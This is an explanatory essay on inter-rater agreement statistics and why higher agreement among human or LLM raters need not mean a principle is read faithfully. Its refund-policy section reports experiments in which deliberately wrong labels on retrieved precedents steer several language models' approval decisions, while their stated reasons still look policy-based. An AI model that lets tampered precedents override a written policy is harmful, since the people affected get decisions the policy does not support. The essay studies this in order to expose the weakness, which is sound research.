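# Does higher agreement between raters show that a written principle is being read correctly?

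## What agreement measures and what it leaves out

Inter-rater agreement measures how often two or more raters give the same case the same label. Linguists and content analysts have long used it to check labels that people assign by hand. AI developers now also use it to check whether people and AI models apply a written principle in the same way. A written principle is a rule or standard, such as a line in the document a developer publishes to describe how its model should behave. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published such a document in January 2026 and calls it a constitution. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on that data. A rater's understanding of one sentence in the constitution can therefore affect how a later model behaves.

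Raters often understand the same written principle differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, and had them label 5,000 responses as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 48.1% of the responses non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Each pair of these LLM judges (language models used as raters) agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses.

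In one disputed case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response gave a detailed outline that omitted both. o3 passed the response because it found no scientific falsehoods in the outline, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it, reasoning that deliberately omitting two well-established theories violated the Spec's requirement for factual accuracy. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Spec leaves it unclear whether a true but partial account counts as factual.

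A developer faced with such a split can rewrite the principle or add precedents, which are past cases that raters see next to the text, usually with the decision for each. Suppose one precedent is a curriculum without evolution, marked "compliant". Next time both judges will probably pass the homeschool response, and agreement will go up. But the standard statistics don't measure whether the judges now read the Model Spec more accurately.

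### The measures

Percentage agreement is the number of cases on which two raters chose the same label, divided by the total number of cases. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both choose "statement" for 20 utterances and "request" for 50, and they disagree on the other 30, so their percentage agreement is 70%.

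Some of that would have happened by luck. One rater used "statement" for 40% of the utterances and the other for 30%. Had each dealt out labels at random in those proportions, they would both have landed on "statement" 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3) and both on "request" 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7), which makes 54% in all. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond luck as a share of the most that was available:

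κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to larger panels, and it was 0.42 for the three judges of the Model Spec. Computational linguists usually want at least 0.8 before they call labels reliable.

Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. If 95% of utterances are statements, two raters guessing in that proportion will agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so observed agreement of 90% is below chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 LLM judges, found that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a common test set of chatbot answers, has a kappa of about 0.48.

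Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead of agreement: α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, attributes alpha's popularity to its flexibility. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. For the 100 utterances, alpha is 0.34, almost the same as kappa.

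Entropy measures how divided a panel is on a single case. If a share q<sub>i</sub> of the raters choose label i, the entropy is −Σ q<sub>i</sub> log₂ q<sub>i</sub>. A panel of ten that splits five to five has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. A nine-to-one split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and a unanimous panel has an entropy of 0.

These formulas all use only the raters' own labels, with no reference label for scoring a rater as right or wrong. A panel that votes nine to one for "compliant" has the same entropy as one that votes nine to one for "violation", and flipping every label in a two-label table doesn't change kappa.

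A single coefficient can also hide low agreement on the cases that matter most. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes four raters who scored the coherence of a question-answering computer character's replies. Alpha was 0.786 over all the replies but 0.097, barely above chance, on the off-topic ones, which were about half the data. The character gave off-topic replies when it had little confidence that it had understood the question. The raters could tell a direct answer from an evasion but could not reliably say which evasions were better. Raters of a written principle could likewise get a good overall score by agreeing on the plain cases, even if their agreement on the close calls was barely above chance, and the close calls are the reason for having precedents.

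### Reliability and validity

Artstein and Poesio distinguish the reliability of labels from their validity. Labels are reliable if different raters would consistently produce them, and valid if they capture the truth about what is being labelled. For a written principle, valid labels match what the words, read in context, require. Labels must be reliable to be valid, because if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the material. But good agreement "cannot ensure validity", because two observers can share a prejudice.

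As Artstein explains, the guidelines are meant to determine the correct label for each case, but researchers usually have no list of those labels to check against, so they measure agreement to see whether the process is reproducible.

When two raters choose between two labels and the text decides every case, their agreement rate sets limits on their average error rate. Wherever they differ, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they differ on 18% of cases, their average error rate is at least 9%. Wherever they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the average could be as high as 91%. As agreement rises, the lowest possible error rate falls and the highest possible rate rises, until at 100% agreement the error rate can be anything from 0% to 100%. Low agreement is therefore evidence that something has gone wrong, while high agreement mostly just removes that evidence.

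Artstein also sets conditions for inferring reliability from agreement. Raters must follow written guidelines and work independently, so that their agreement comes from a shared understanding of the guidelines and not from discussing particular cases. Precedents make independence harder to achieve, because raters who never talk to each other but consult the same file of decisions share more than the text, and some may just follow the file (known as herding). A defender of precedents could fairly answer that the file is now part of the guidelines, but the agreement then shows a shared understanding of text and file together, not how much of it the text alone would have produced. James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement.

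### How a wrong reading raises agreement

Suppose two raters label each case "compliant" or "violation", the text decides every case, and each rater gives the faithful label with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right, which has probability p². They also agree when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)², since with two labels there is only one way to be wrong. So

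agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If the faithful labels divide evenly between the two options, agreement by luck is ½, and

κ = (agreement − ½) / ½ = (2p − 1)²

Raters who are right 60% of the time agree on 52% of cases, with a kappa of 0.04. Agreement rises to 82% and kappa to 0.64 whether they improve until they are right 90% of the time or deteriorate until they are right only 10% of the time. Kappa here equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of cases each rater gets right, and squaring removes the sign that distinguishes raters who do better than a coin from raters who do worse.

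The model assumes two evenly balanced labels, equally good raters, equally hard cases, no influence between raters, and a text that always has an answer. Only some of these assumptions are easy to relax.

A p of 0.1 on every case seems far-fetched, since hardly anyone takes a whole document to mean its opposite, but it is quite ordinary on cases that depend on one misunderstood word. Suppose each rater gets 95% of 80 plain cases right, but only half of another 20 that depend on a word the raters are unsure of. Overall agreement is about 82% and accuracy is 86%. If all the raters then adopt the same wrong meaning of the word, and their accuracy on the 20 cases falls to 5%, agreement rises to about 90% while overall accuracy falls to 77%.

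With a third label, raters who are usually wrong agree less often than raters who are usually right, but only if their mistakes are spread across the wrong labels. Two raters who are each right 10% of the time and otherwise pick evenly between two wrong labels agree on about 42% of cases. If a shared misreading leads them to always pick the same wrong label when they err, they agree on 82%, the same as with two labels.

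Independence is the assumption with the least going for it when the raters are LLM judges. If the two raters' errors have a correlation ρ, the formula gains a term:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² + 2ρp(1 − p)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ on 400 pairs of responses with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from different companies did not help much. Across the six frontier models in the study, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different providers and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. The experiment does not identify the cause, and choosing the better of two responses is a different task from applying a principle,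 so the correlation may differ there. If it were also 0.56, with p at 0.6, the formula gives 79% agreement instead of the 52% expected from independent errors, though neither rater is more accurate. Anything that correlates raters' errors, including a shared file of precedents, could have this effect.

Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, found what looks like shared misreading in a task closer to applying a principle. Three LLMs from different companies used a written codebook and the same 17 worked examples to diagnose why pupils had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 against the reference labels. The models tended to make the same mistake, diagnosing a gap in the pupil's understanding of concepts where the reference labels gave a different diagnosis.

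Two researchers set those reference labels from the codebook and the transcripts, without seeing the models' answers. They initially disagreed on 29 of the 100 excerpts (kappa = 0.59) before settling their differences, so the reference labels are also open to doubt. The study shows that models can agree strongly with one another while agreeing much less with people who applied the same codebook. It is less conclusive about who read the codebook correctly.

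More refined statistics still need a reference. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) computed a standard coefficient of internal consistency of 0.522 for a judge that was wrong on 4.7% of its verdicts, and 0.523 for the error-free verdicts on the same answers.

### Two lawyers and the talking points

In the cases so far, the text settled the correct answer, but often it doesn't. A study of US government records shows how that affects an agreement score. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to federal records, with exceptions. One of them, the deliberative process privilege, lets an agency withhold material that predates a decision and was part of the deliberation over it. Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021), in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, wanted labelled examples for training software to spot such material.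 Baron, a lawyer who specialises in the Act, and a second specialist lawyer independently labelled 447 paragraphs from the Clinton White House.

| | Second lawyer: not privileged | Second lawyer: privileged |
|---|---|---|
| Baron: not privileged | 212 | 69 |
| Baron: privileged | 6 | 160 |

The two lawyers agreed on 372 of 447 paragraphs, or 83%. Chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.67. In 69 of the 75 disagreements, the second lawyer applied the privilege more widely than the first.

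When the two lawyers compared notes, they found that many of the disputed paragraphs came from talking points and question-and-answer sheets, which staff write for an official about to announce a policy in public. The courts had not settled whether the privilege covers these documents, so both lawyers could cite a ruling in support. In one 2018 ruling, the federal district court in Washington protected talking points, reasoning that drafters need to know their advice will stay confidential whether or not the speaker follows the script. In another ruling that year, the same court refused to extend the privilege that far, because many important public statements would then fall outside the Act.

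Baron and colleagues observe that consistent decisions on the talking points would have raised measured agreement. It would have risen whether the rule was that talking points are always privileged or that they never are. The lawyers instead talked until they agreed on all 75 paragraphs, with Baron giving way on 58 of the 69 where the second lawyer had applied the privilege more widely. This gave the software a clean set of labels, but the two lawyers could not settle a conflict between court rulings by agreeing with each other.

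### What a rise can mean

When agreement rises after a developer adds precedents, the raters may be reading the principle more accurately. They may instead have come to share a misreading. Or they may have adopted a convention on a point the text leaves open, as the lawyers would have done with a rule about talking points. A convention makes the labels converge without making them more or less faithful to the text, because the text required neither answer.

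Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, draws matching distinctions for courts. Inconsistency is the chance that two judges would decide the same case differently. Error is the share of cases decided against what the law requires, and indeterminacy is the share in which the law requires no single result. Fischman imagines a court whose two judges are perfectly consistent because they get every case wrong in the same way. Adding a third judge who gets every case right would increase inconsistency and reduce error.

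Conventions can be useful. Fischman points out that consistent decisions let people predict how a court will treat them and ensure that similar parties are treated alike, even if the consistency doesn't come from the law. In law, a long-standing practice can even become evidence of what the text means. A developer has similar reasons to want one answer on homeschool curricula, whichever it is. But the developer may then mistake that answer for what the principle required all along, and treat the rise in agreement as proof.

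To tell a convention from a misreading, one has to know which cases the text leaves open, and raters disagree about that too. Fischman shows that decisions alone can establish only which combinations of error rate and indeterminacy rate are possible. The more cases one takes to be open, the less error one needs to explain the disagreement. If the law had an answer for all 447 of the lawyers' paragraphs, their average error rate before they met was at least 8%, but if it had no answer for the 75 they disputed, they may have made no errors.

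The homeschool curriculum raises the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues treat the Model Spec as ambiguous here and, if so, a precedent allowing the omission would set a convention. On Claude 4 Sonnet's reading, the Spec's demand for accuracy already decided the case. If that is right, every rater who followed the precedent would be making a mistake, but agreement would rise by the same amount.

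## Refund requests decided with relabelled past cases

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a made-up Airbnb refund request to test how precedents change the way a language model applies a written policy. A guest rents an apartment for five nights and finds on the first day that the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The guest reports it that day with a video, and the host replies that the tank is small and refills in an hour. The guest stays but asks Airbnb for a refund. The researchers' paraphrase of Airbnb's policy covers an advertised amenity that does not function but excludes minor inconveniences, and the hot water problem could count as either.

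Without precedents, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six runs. Yao and colleagues then showed it three precedents, which were near-copies of the request altered so that the policy called for denial. In one, the shower head only sprayed a little to one side; in another, the guests had emptied the tank by leaving the hot tap on for an hour; and in the third, they complained three weeks after checkout with no evidence. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six runs when these precedents were labelled DENY, and in all six when they were labelled APPROVE.

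Without precedents, the six runs split three-three, so 6 of the 15 possible pairs matched, an agreement rate of 40%. With precedents, the runs agreed 100% of the time, whether all three precedents were labelled DENY, the right decision, or APPROVE, the wrong one. A developer who looked only at agreement would have seen the same improvement from the correct file as from the corrupted one. The same will happen with any evenly split request, because agreement is lowest at an even split and rises whichever way the approval rate moves.

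The six runs came from one model, so they are not six raters who might understand the policy differently. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) makes this point about its own experiment, in which GPT-4o decided a legal appeal 100 times. Human judges differ in their experience, whereas runs of one model differ only by chance. When Posner and Saran later repeated the 100 decisions with the same settings, 24 came out differently. The 40% therefore measures how much DeepSeek's decisions varied between runs, not how much several readers disagreed about a clause. A developer who reruns a single LLM judge to check its consistency would still see the figure jump.

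### Changing the labels and the facts separately

Yao and colleagues used nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules, the US tax agency's rules on waiving penalties, Apple's warranty and Allianz's travel insurance. With an AI assistant, they paraphrased each policy as five or six numbered criteria and wrote 310 requests. They kept the 65 requests, including the hot-water case, that DeepSeek approved in some but not all of four trial runs.

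For each request, they wrote three near-copies whose facts called for approval and three whose facts called for denial. They showed each set of three as precedents, with every label set to APPROVE, every label set to DENY, or no labels. The label effect is the approval rate when the precedents are labelled APPROVE minus the rate when the same precedents are labelled DENY, averaged over the two sets. The facts contrast is the approval rate with unlabelled precedents whose facts call for approval minus the rate with unlabelled precedents whose facts call for denial.

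Without precedents, DeepSeek approved the requests 51.5% of the time. With precedents, its approval rates were:

| Precedents shown | Labelled APPROVE | No label | Labelled DENY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserve approval | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| Deserve denial | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |

Switching the precedents' labels from DENY to APPROVE raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 33.6 points when the precedents deserved approval and by 44.6 points when they deserved denial. The average, 39.1 points, is DeepSeek's label effect, which was positive under all nine policies.

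Four trial runs identify close calls only roughly. In 34 further runs per request without precedents, only 24 of the 65 requests stayed between 25% and 75% approval, and DeepSeek leaned clearly one way on the other 41. The label effect differed little between the two groups, at 35.1 points on the 24 requests and 41.5 points on the 41.

The most extreme approval rates came from wrong labels. With correct labels, approval was 40.0% or 32.1%, but wrong labels raised it to 76.7% or lowered it to 6.4%. Sensible reasoning could produce this pattern. In one formal model of legal precedent, which Yao and colleagues cite, a court that has ruled for one side must do so again whenever that side's case is no weaker than before. If a guest with a crooked shower head got a refund, a guest with only ten minutes of hot water has a better claim and should get one too. Denying the refund for the crooked shower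 head doesn't determine how to decide the better claim. DeepSeek may therefore have reasoned quite well from wrongly labelled cases, but this can't fully explain the results, because correct denials also took the hot-water request from three approvals to none. In any case, the model's instructions were to apply the written criteria, and the crooked shower head didn't qualify for a refund under them.

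DeepSeek's explanations would not have revealed the problem. When it approved one request shown alongside the wrongly approved cases, it wrote that the advertised hot water was an amenity that did not function and cited the relevant criterion. A rater who had seen only the policy could have written the same explanation.

### The seven models

Many of the original near-copies depended on a different criterion from the request itself. In one precedent for the hot-water case, for example, the host cancelled the booking. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote a second, "same-rule" set, in which they changed only the details that made the request a close call. They tested both sets on DeepSeek and on the small, middle and large Claude and GPT models. The table gives the effects in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a result whose 95% interval includes zero.

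| Model | Label effect, original | Label effect, same-rule | Facts contrast, original | Facts contrast, same-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* | −3.6* | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
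| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* | +2.3* | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Four of the seven models followed the labels. The study detected no positive label effect in GPT-6.1 Terra or in the largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Sol moved slightly away from the labels in the same-rule set. But an average effect can be near zero because opposite shifts on individual requests cancel out. With the same-rule precedents, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approval rate on 11 requests and lowered it on 20. Every model except DeepSeek had only three runs per condition, so chance could explain some of those shifts.

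Yao and colleagues tried two instructions to reduce DeepSeek's label effect, and neither came close to removing it. A sentence warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria determine the outcome lowered the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points. A direct order not to rely on recorded decisions lowered it to 29.1. The intervals for the two instructions overlap widely, so the warning may not work better than the order. Letting DeepSeek write out its reasoning before answering didn't remove the effect either. In a separate experiment with six fictional policies, the effect was 37.5 points with written reasoning and 55.1 without.

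The effect depended heavily on how closely the precedents resembled the request. When DeepSeek was given near-copies of some other request under the same policy, the label effect shrank from 39.6 points to 6.3, too small for the study to detect reliably. This fits the results of *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), in which 12 models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. A conversation full of earlier "yes" or "no" verdicts on other items shifted the chance of a "no" by only about five percentage points on average. But the standardised effect was roughly twice as large on items where the model's answers had varied when it was given them alone. A wrong label therefore seems to do the most damage on close calls, which are the cases precedents are meant to settle.

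A system that looks up past cases will normally pick the most similar ones. Yao and colleagues put all 780 near-copies in a store and used a keyword search to choose three for each request. For 61 of the 65 requests, all three were near-copies of that request. Flipping every label in the store moved DeepSeek's approval rate 24.9 points towards the flipped labels. The shift was 15.6 points when the store held no near-copies of the request being decided. The study detected no such shift for Opus or Sol.

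Yao and colleagues note that earlier work on showing past decisions to raters, such as Chen and Zhang's Case Law Grounding, took the recorded outcomes as given. Their results suggest that a developer using one of the four label-following models should check the labels before relying on them.

### Precedents without labels

If labels can mislead, a cautious developer might remove them and show only the facts of past cases. The facts contrast shows that those facts also influence decisions. Surprisingly, all six Claude and GPT models approved requests less often beside similar cases that deserved approval than beside similar cases that deserved denial. The difference ranged from about 13 to 41 points, and it appeared even in Opus, Terra and Sol, where the study had detected no positive label effect.

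The hot-water request again produced the most extreme results. DeepSeek approved it in all six runs when it appeared beside three unlabelled cases that deserved denial. It approved the request in none of six runs when the unlabelled cases deserved approval (a cancelled booking, a winter stay with no hot water and an apartment with no running water), and called ten minutes of hot water a minor inconvenience. Agreement between runs rose from 40% to 100% with both sets of cases, although neither set included any decisions. The policy and the request stayed the same, so the neighbouring cases changed which clause DeepSeek applied.

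Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may use the stronger cases to infer what feature the request lacks, whether or not the policy makes that feature decisive. Or the stronger cases may lead the model to apply a higher standard, as a good essay can make the next one look worse. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for the second explanation. When older language models scored documents for relevance, on most topics they gave lower scores to documents that followed highly relevant ones, although one model did the opposite in longer batches. The refund data don't separate the two explanations. DeepSeek's facts contrast was about −25 points both on requests that human readers would approve and on requests they would deny.

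### The check against human readers

Those human readers were three annotators who had not helped write the materials. They judged 40 of the requests and 70 of the precedents from the written policy alone, without knowing the study's conditions or the authors' labels, and settled each final answer by consensus. Their answers matched the authors' labels on all 70 precedents, so it is fairly safe to call the flipped labels wrong.

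Yao and colleagues used the annotators' answers as reference labels for 39 of the 40 requests and measured how often each model matched them. DeepSeek's match rate was 20.5 points higher than without precedents when the precedents carried the same label as the annotators' answer, and 18.6 points lower when they carried the opposite label. A rater that copies the precedents' labels would produce the same result, so the gain isn't evidence that DeepSeek understood the policy better.

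The results for the largest models are harder to explain. Retrieving past cases with their correct labels lowered Opus's match with the annotators by 19.7 points and Sol's by 15.4, compared with providing no precedents. These models did not follow labels in general. Replacing the correct labels with wrong ones raised Opus's match by 12.0 points, still about 8 points below its level without precedents. The same change lowered DeepSeek's match by 23.9 points.

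The facts of the retrieved cases are a likely cause of the drop. Sol matched the annotators in 94.9% of decisions without precedents, and matched them less often in all four conditions that showed it unlabelled cases. The facts can't explain why Opus did better with wrong labels, because they stayed the same when the labels flipped. Perhaps Opus looks for ways the request differs from a correctly labelled case, but the experiment doesn't test that.

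Opus and Sol did not necessarily read the policy less faithfully with precedents, because the policy did not directly decide 35 of the 40 annotated requests. For those 35, the reference label is the answer three people agreed on, so a model that departs from it has not necessarily made a mistake. If the annotators found the better reading, correct precedents made two strong models worse, but if the text allows either answer, the results show only that the models' choices are easy to change. The annotators also read the requests and the near-copies in random order, so comparisons between cases could have influenced them too.

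The hot-water case is even less clear under Airbnb's actual rules. Airbnb's *Rebooking and Refund Policy for homes* (2025) covers special amenities that do not work, such as a pool, hot tub or heating, and has no exclusion for minor inconveniences. It also allows partial refunds, which depend partly on how severe the problem is. The request is a close call between APPROVE and DENY under the paraphrase, but a faithful reading of Airbnb's own text might well lead to a small partial refund.

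The results may also not generalize to other requests or models. Yao and colleagues chose requests on which DeepSeek's decisions wavered, and the Claude and GPT models might react differently to requests on which their own decisions waver. The researchers wrote the near-copies for the experiment, and an archive of real refund decisions would rarely hold six near-copies of each new request. Opus 5.5 was not the strongest Claude model available, since Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.2 as its most capable model for technical work. The effects varied so much within each model family that a developer would have to test any new model.

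### Human judges and a war-crimes precedent

People can be much less responsive to precedent than these models were. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked US federal judges to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case based on a real one from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether a person is guilty of aiding a crime only if they directed the aid specifically towards it. Half the judges received an earlier tribunal decision that required specific direction, which favoured reversing the conviction, and the other half received one that did not, which favoured upholding it. The experiment separately varied whether the defendant was remorseful or had publicly ridiculed the tribunal.

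The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45%. Their written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character. In a follow-up, *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn compared the 31 judges with 91 law students and found that the students followed the law and ignored sympathy. The effect of precedent was also barely detectable beyond this small American sample, when Spamann and colleagues tested 299 judges from seven countries in *Judges in the Lab* (2021).

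Posner and Saran gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, with summaries in place of the longest documents, and it behaved like the students. When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, a rate 60 percentage points higher than the judges'. In 12 of 14 further tests with other models or settings, the results were also closer to the students' than to the judges'.

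Unlike the labels in the refund experiment, each of these precedents was an appeals court's reasoned decision about what the law meant, and nobody had tampered with it. A rater has a much better reason to follow such a decision than a bare "APPROVE" on a refund for a crooked shower head. But the two precedents gave opposite answers about the same statute, and GPT-4o upheld the conviction less often when it saw the one that favoured reversal. Its tendency to follow precedent doesn't show which decision read the statute correctly. Posner and Saran conclude that no objective standard exists for saying whether GPT-4o or the judges decided better.

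A later experiment did have an answer key. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a dispute over which state's law governed the damages for a car accident, and it chose the designated answer in all 200 runs. Of the 61 federal judges who had decided the same dispute, 52% chose it. In half the versions of the case, the designated answer depended on a flexible South Dakota standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experiment's designers took that to be the state where both parties lived. Posner and Saran are not certain that South Dakota law requires this, and they suggest that some judges who did not choose the designated answer were using the discretion that the standard gave them.

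## Annotators who see a suggestion before they decide

Some labelling projects go further than precedents and show the rater a proposed answer to the case itself, often from a language model. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, measured how such suggestions affect agreement and accuracy.

The participants were 124 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They labelled news articles as left, centre or right. The articles came from AllSides, a website that gathers coverage of the same story from outlets with different leanings. Each participant read the headline and a short excerpt from three articles about one story, one from each side, without seeing the publishers' names. They labelled each article and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, then saw the same article with GPT-4o's label and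 explanation and chose again. Half the participants saw a one-sentence explanation and the other half saw three bullet points. In total, they made 372 judgments on 60 articles, each with a first and a final answer.

After seeing GPT's answers, participants agreed more with one another. Average alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.28, but the share of answers that matched the reference labels stayed the same.

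| | Judgments | Matched reference, before | Matched reference, after | Matched GPT, before | Matched GPT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT matched the reference | 184 | 68% | 76% | 68% | 76% |
| GPT did not match it | 188 | 26% | 18% | 55% | 68% |
| All | 372 | 47% | 47% | 61% | 72% |

Participants changed 51 answers. They moved 19 onto the reference label and 19 off it, so the number of answers matching it was 173 both before and after the changes.

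The shifts cancelled out because GPT was hardly better at the task than the participants. Its labels matched the reference in 49% of the judgments. If they had matched in 90%, and participants had still shifted by about 8 points in either direction, participants' accuracy would have risen by about 6 points. Agreement could have risen at either level of GPT accuracy.

Participants also became more confident, and by almost the same amount whether GPT matched the reference label (0.46 points) or not (0.45). Longer explanations seemed more persuasive. Participants changed 37 of 186 answers after reading three bullet points and 14 of 186 after reading one sentence. GPT wrote the two versions in separate runs and gave different labels to 8 of the 60 articles, but the difference in changed answers remained when Wang and colleagues excluded those articles.

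The study had no control group that read the articles twice without GPT, so some people may have changed their answers simply because they took a second look. But a second look would hardly explain the direction of the changes. When participants who had disagreed with GPT changed their answers, they switched to GPT's label 42 times and to the remaining label only 6 times.

### The publisher's rating as a reference label

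Wang and colleagues gave each article the AllSides rating of its publisher, which is a crude measure of the political leaning of an excerpt of about 77 words. A left-leaning newspaper can open a story with a plain account of a court ruling, and a participant who labels that excerpt "centre" may have read it correctly but will count as wrong.

To check the ratings, two trained researchers independently labelled the 60 excerpts. They agreed with each other on 55 (kappa = 0.87), and one matched the publisher's rating on 54 and the other on 49. Most excerpts therefore probably contained enough evidence for a careful reader to recover the publisher's rating, although the participants matched it only 47% of the time. When the researchers disagreed with that rating, they tended to choose "centre" for an article from a left- or right-leaning publisher. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the ratings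 as a convention and treat the borderline articles as ambiguous.

Some of the participants who moved away from the reference label may have swapped one defensible reading for another. Before they saw GPT's suggestion, participants matched the label only 26% of the time on the articles where GPT would miss it, so these excerpts may have been unusually hard, or the publisher's rating may have fitted them badly. The rise in agreement still isn't better evidence of accuracy, because accuracy didn't improve if the ratings are roughly right, and the study can't measure it if they are badly wrong.

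### How raters herd

Participants in the news study, who never saw one another's labels, converged because many of them moved towards the same suggestion. Raters who see earlier labels can converge without any outside suggestion by following those labels, which is called herding. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons perfectly and cares only about being right.

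In the paper's model, people take turns choosing between two options. Each person has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not the evidence behind those choices. An informational cascade begins when the earlier choices outweigh any evidence the next person could have, which makes copying them that person's best choice. One of the paper's examples is a journal referee who learns that two other journals have already rejected the manuscript.

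Suppose several raters take turns deciding whether one response complies with a principle. The principle's text determines the correct answer, and yes and no are equally likely at the start. Each rater's own reading has an independent two-in-three chance of being right. If the evidence is tied, the rater goes with their own reading.

The first rater has only their own reading and follows it. The second does the same, because their reading either supports the first label or produces a tie. The third rater can therefore infer both earlier readings from the labels. If the first two labels match, they outweigh a single conflicting reading, so the third rater copies them regardless of their own reading. The fourth rater knows this and learns nothing from the third label, so they and everyone after them also copy the first two. If the first two labels differ, they cancel out and the third rater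 is in the same position as the first.

The first two raters are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they split, and the process starts again with the next two. So the probability that the eventual cascade is wrong is

(1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5

In the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people who find both options equally likely toss a coin instead of following their own evidence. The second person's choice then reveals less about their evidence, and the probability of a wrong cascade rises to 2/7.

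The next table compares nine raters who work independently with nine who see all the earlier labels, using the first tie rule.

| | Independent raters | Raters who see earlier labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two raters agree | 56% | 86% |
| Chance that a single label is wrong | 33% | 25% |
| Chance that the majority is wrong | 14% | 21% |

Copying is rational because it makes individual labels more accurate on average. But it makes the majority less accurate, because later labels add no evidence once a cascade begins. If the first two raters agree, the rest will copy them, so a unanimous panel of nine, or even a hundred, will contain only two raters' worth of evidence.

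If each rater consults a file of precedents before adding a decision to it, the file could build up in much the same way, though its entries would concern similar cases instead of the same one. A developer who counted the matching decisions would then overestimate how many people had independently read the principle that way.

The risk of a wrong cascade depends heavily on how accurate the raters' own readings are. If each rater is right with probability p, the risk is (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²). This is 31% for raters who are right 60% of the time, but only about 1% for raters who are right 90% of the time. Cascades rest on so little evidence that, as Bikhchandani and colleagues show, a small amount of new public information can reverse one, however many people have joined it.

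### Tests with people and language models

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. Each participant privately saw a draw from one of two urns, then publicly predicted which urn it came from, knowing the earlier predictions. Participants earned money for correct predictions. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early predictions made it rational to follow them.

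Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and added a version that rewarded participants for conforming to one another. They too observed substantial cascades. Annotators whose pay depends on matching other annotators can likewise earn more by copying an earlier label, even when they think it is wrong.

People may also conform without making any such calculation. Asch found in 1951 that people may go along with a group's strikingly wrong judgment even when they clearly understand it is wrong, as Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues recount in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020). They also cite *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz and colleagues, 2011) as evidence that social influence can bias groups, whereas combining many independent opinions often gives an accurate answer.

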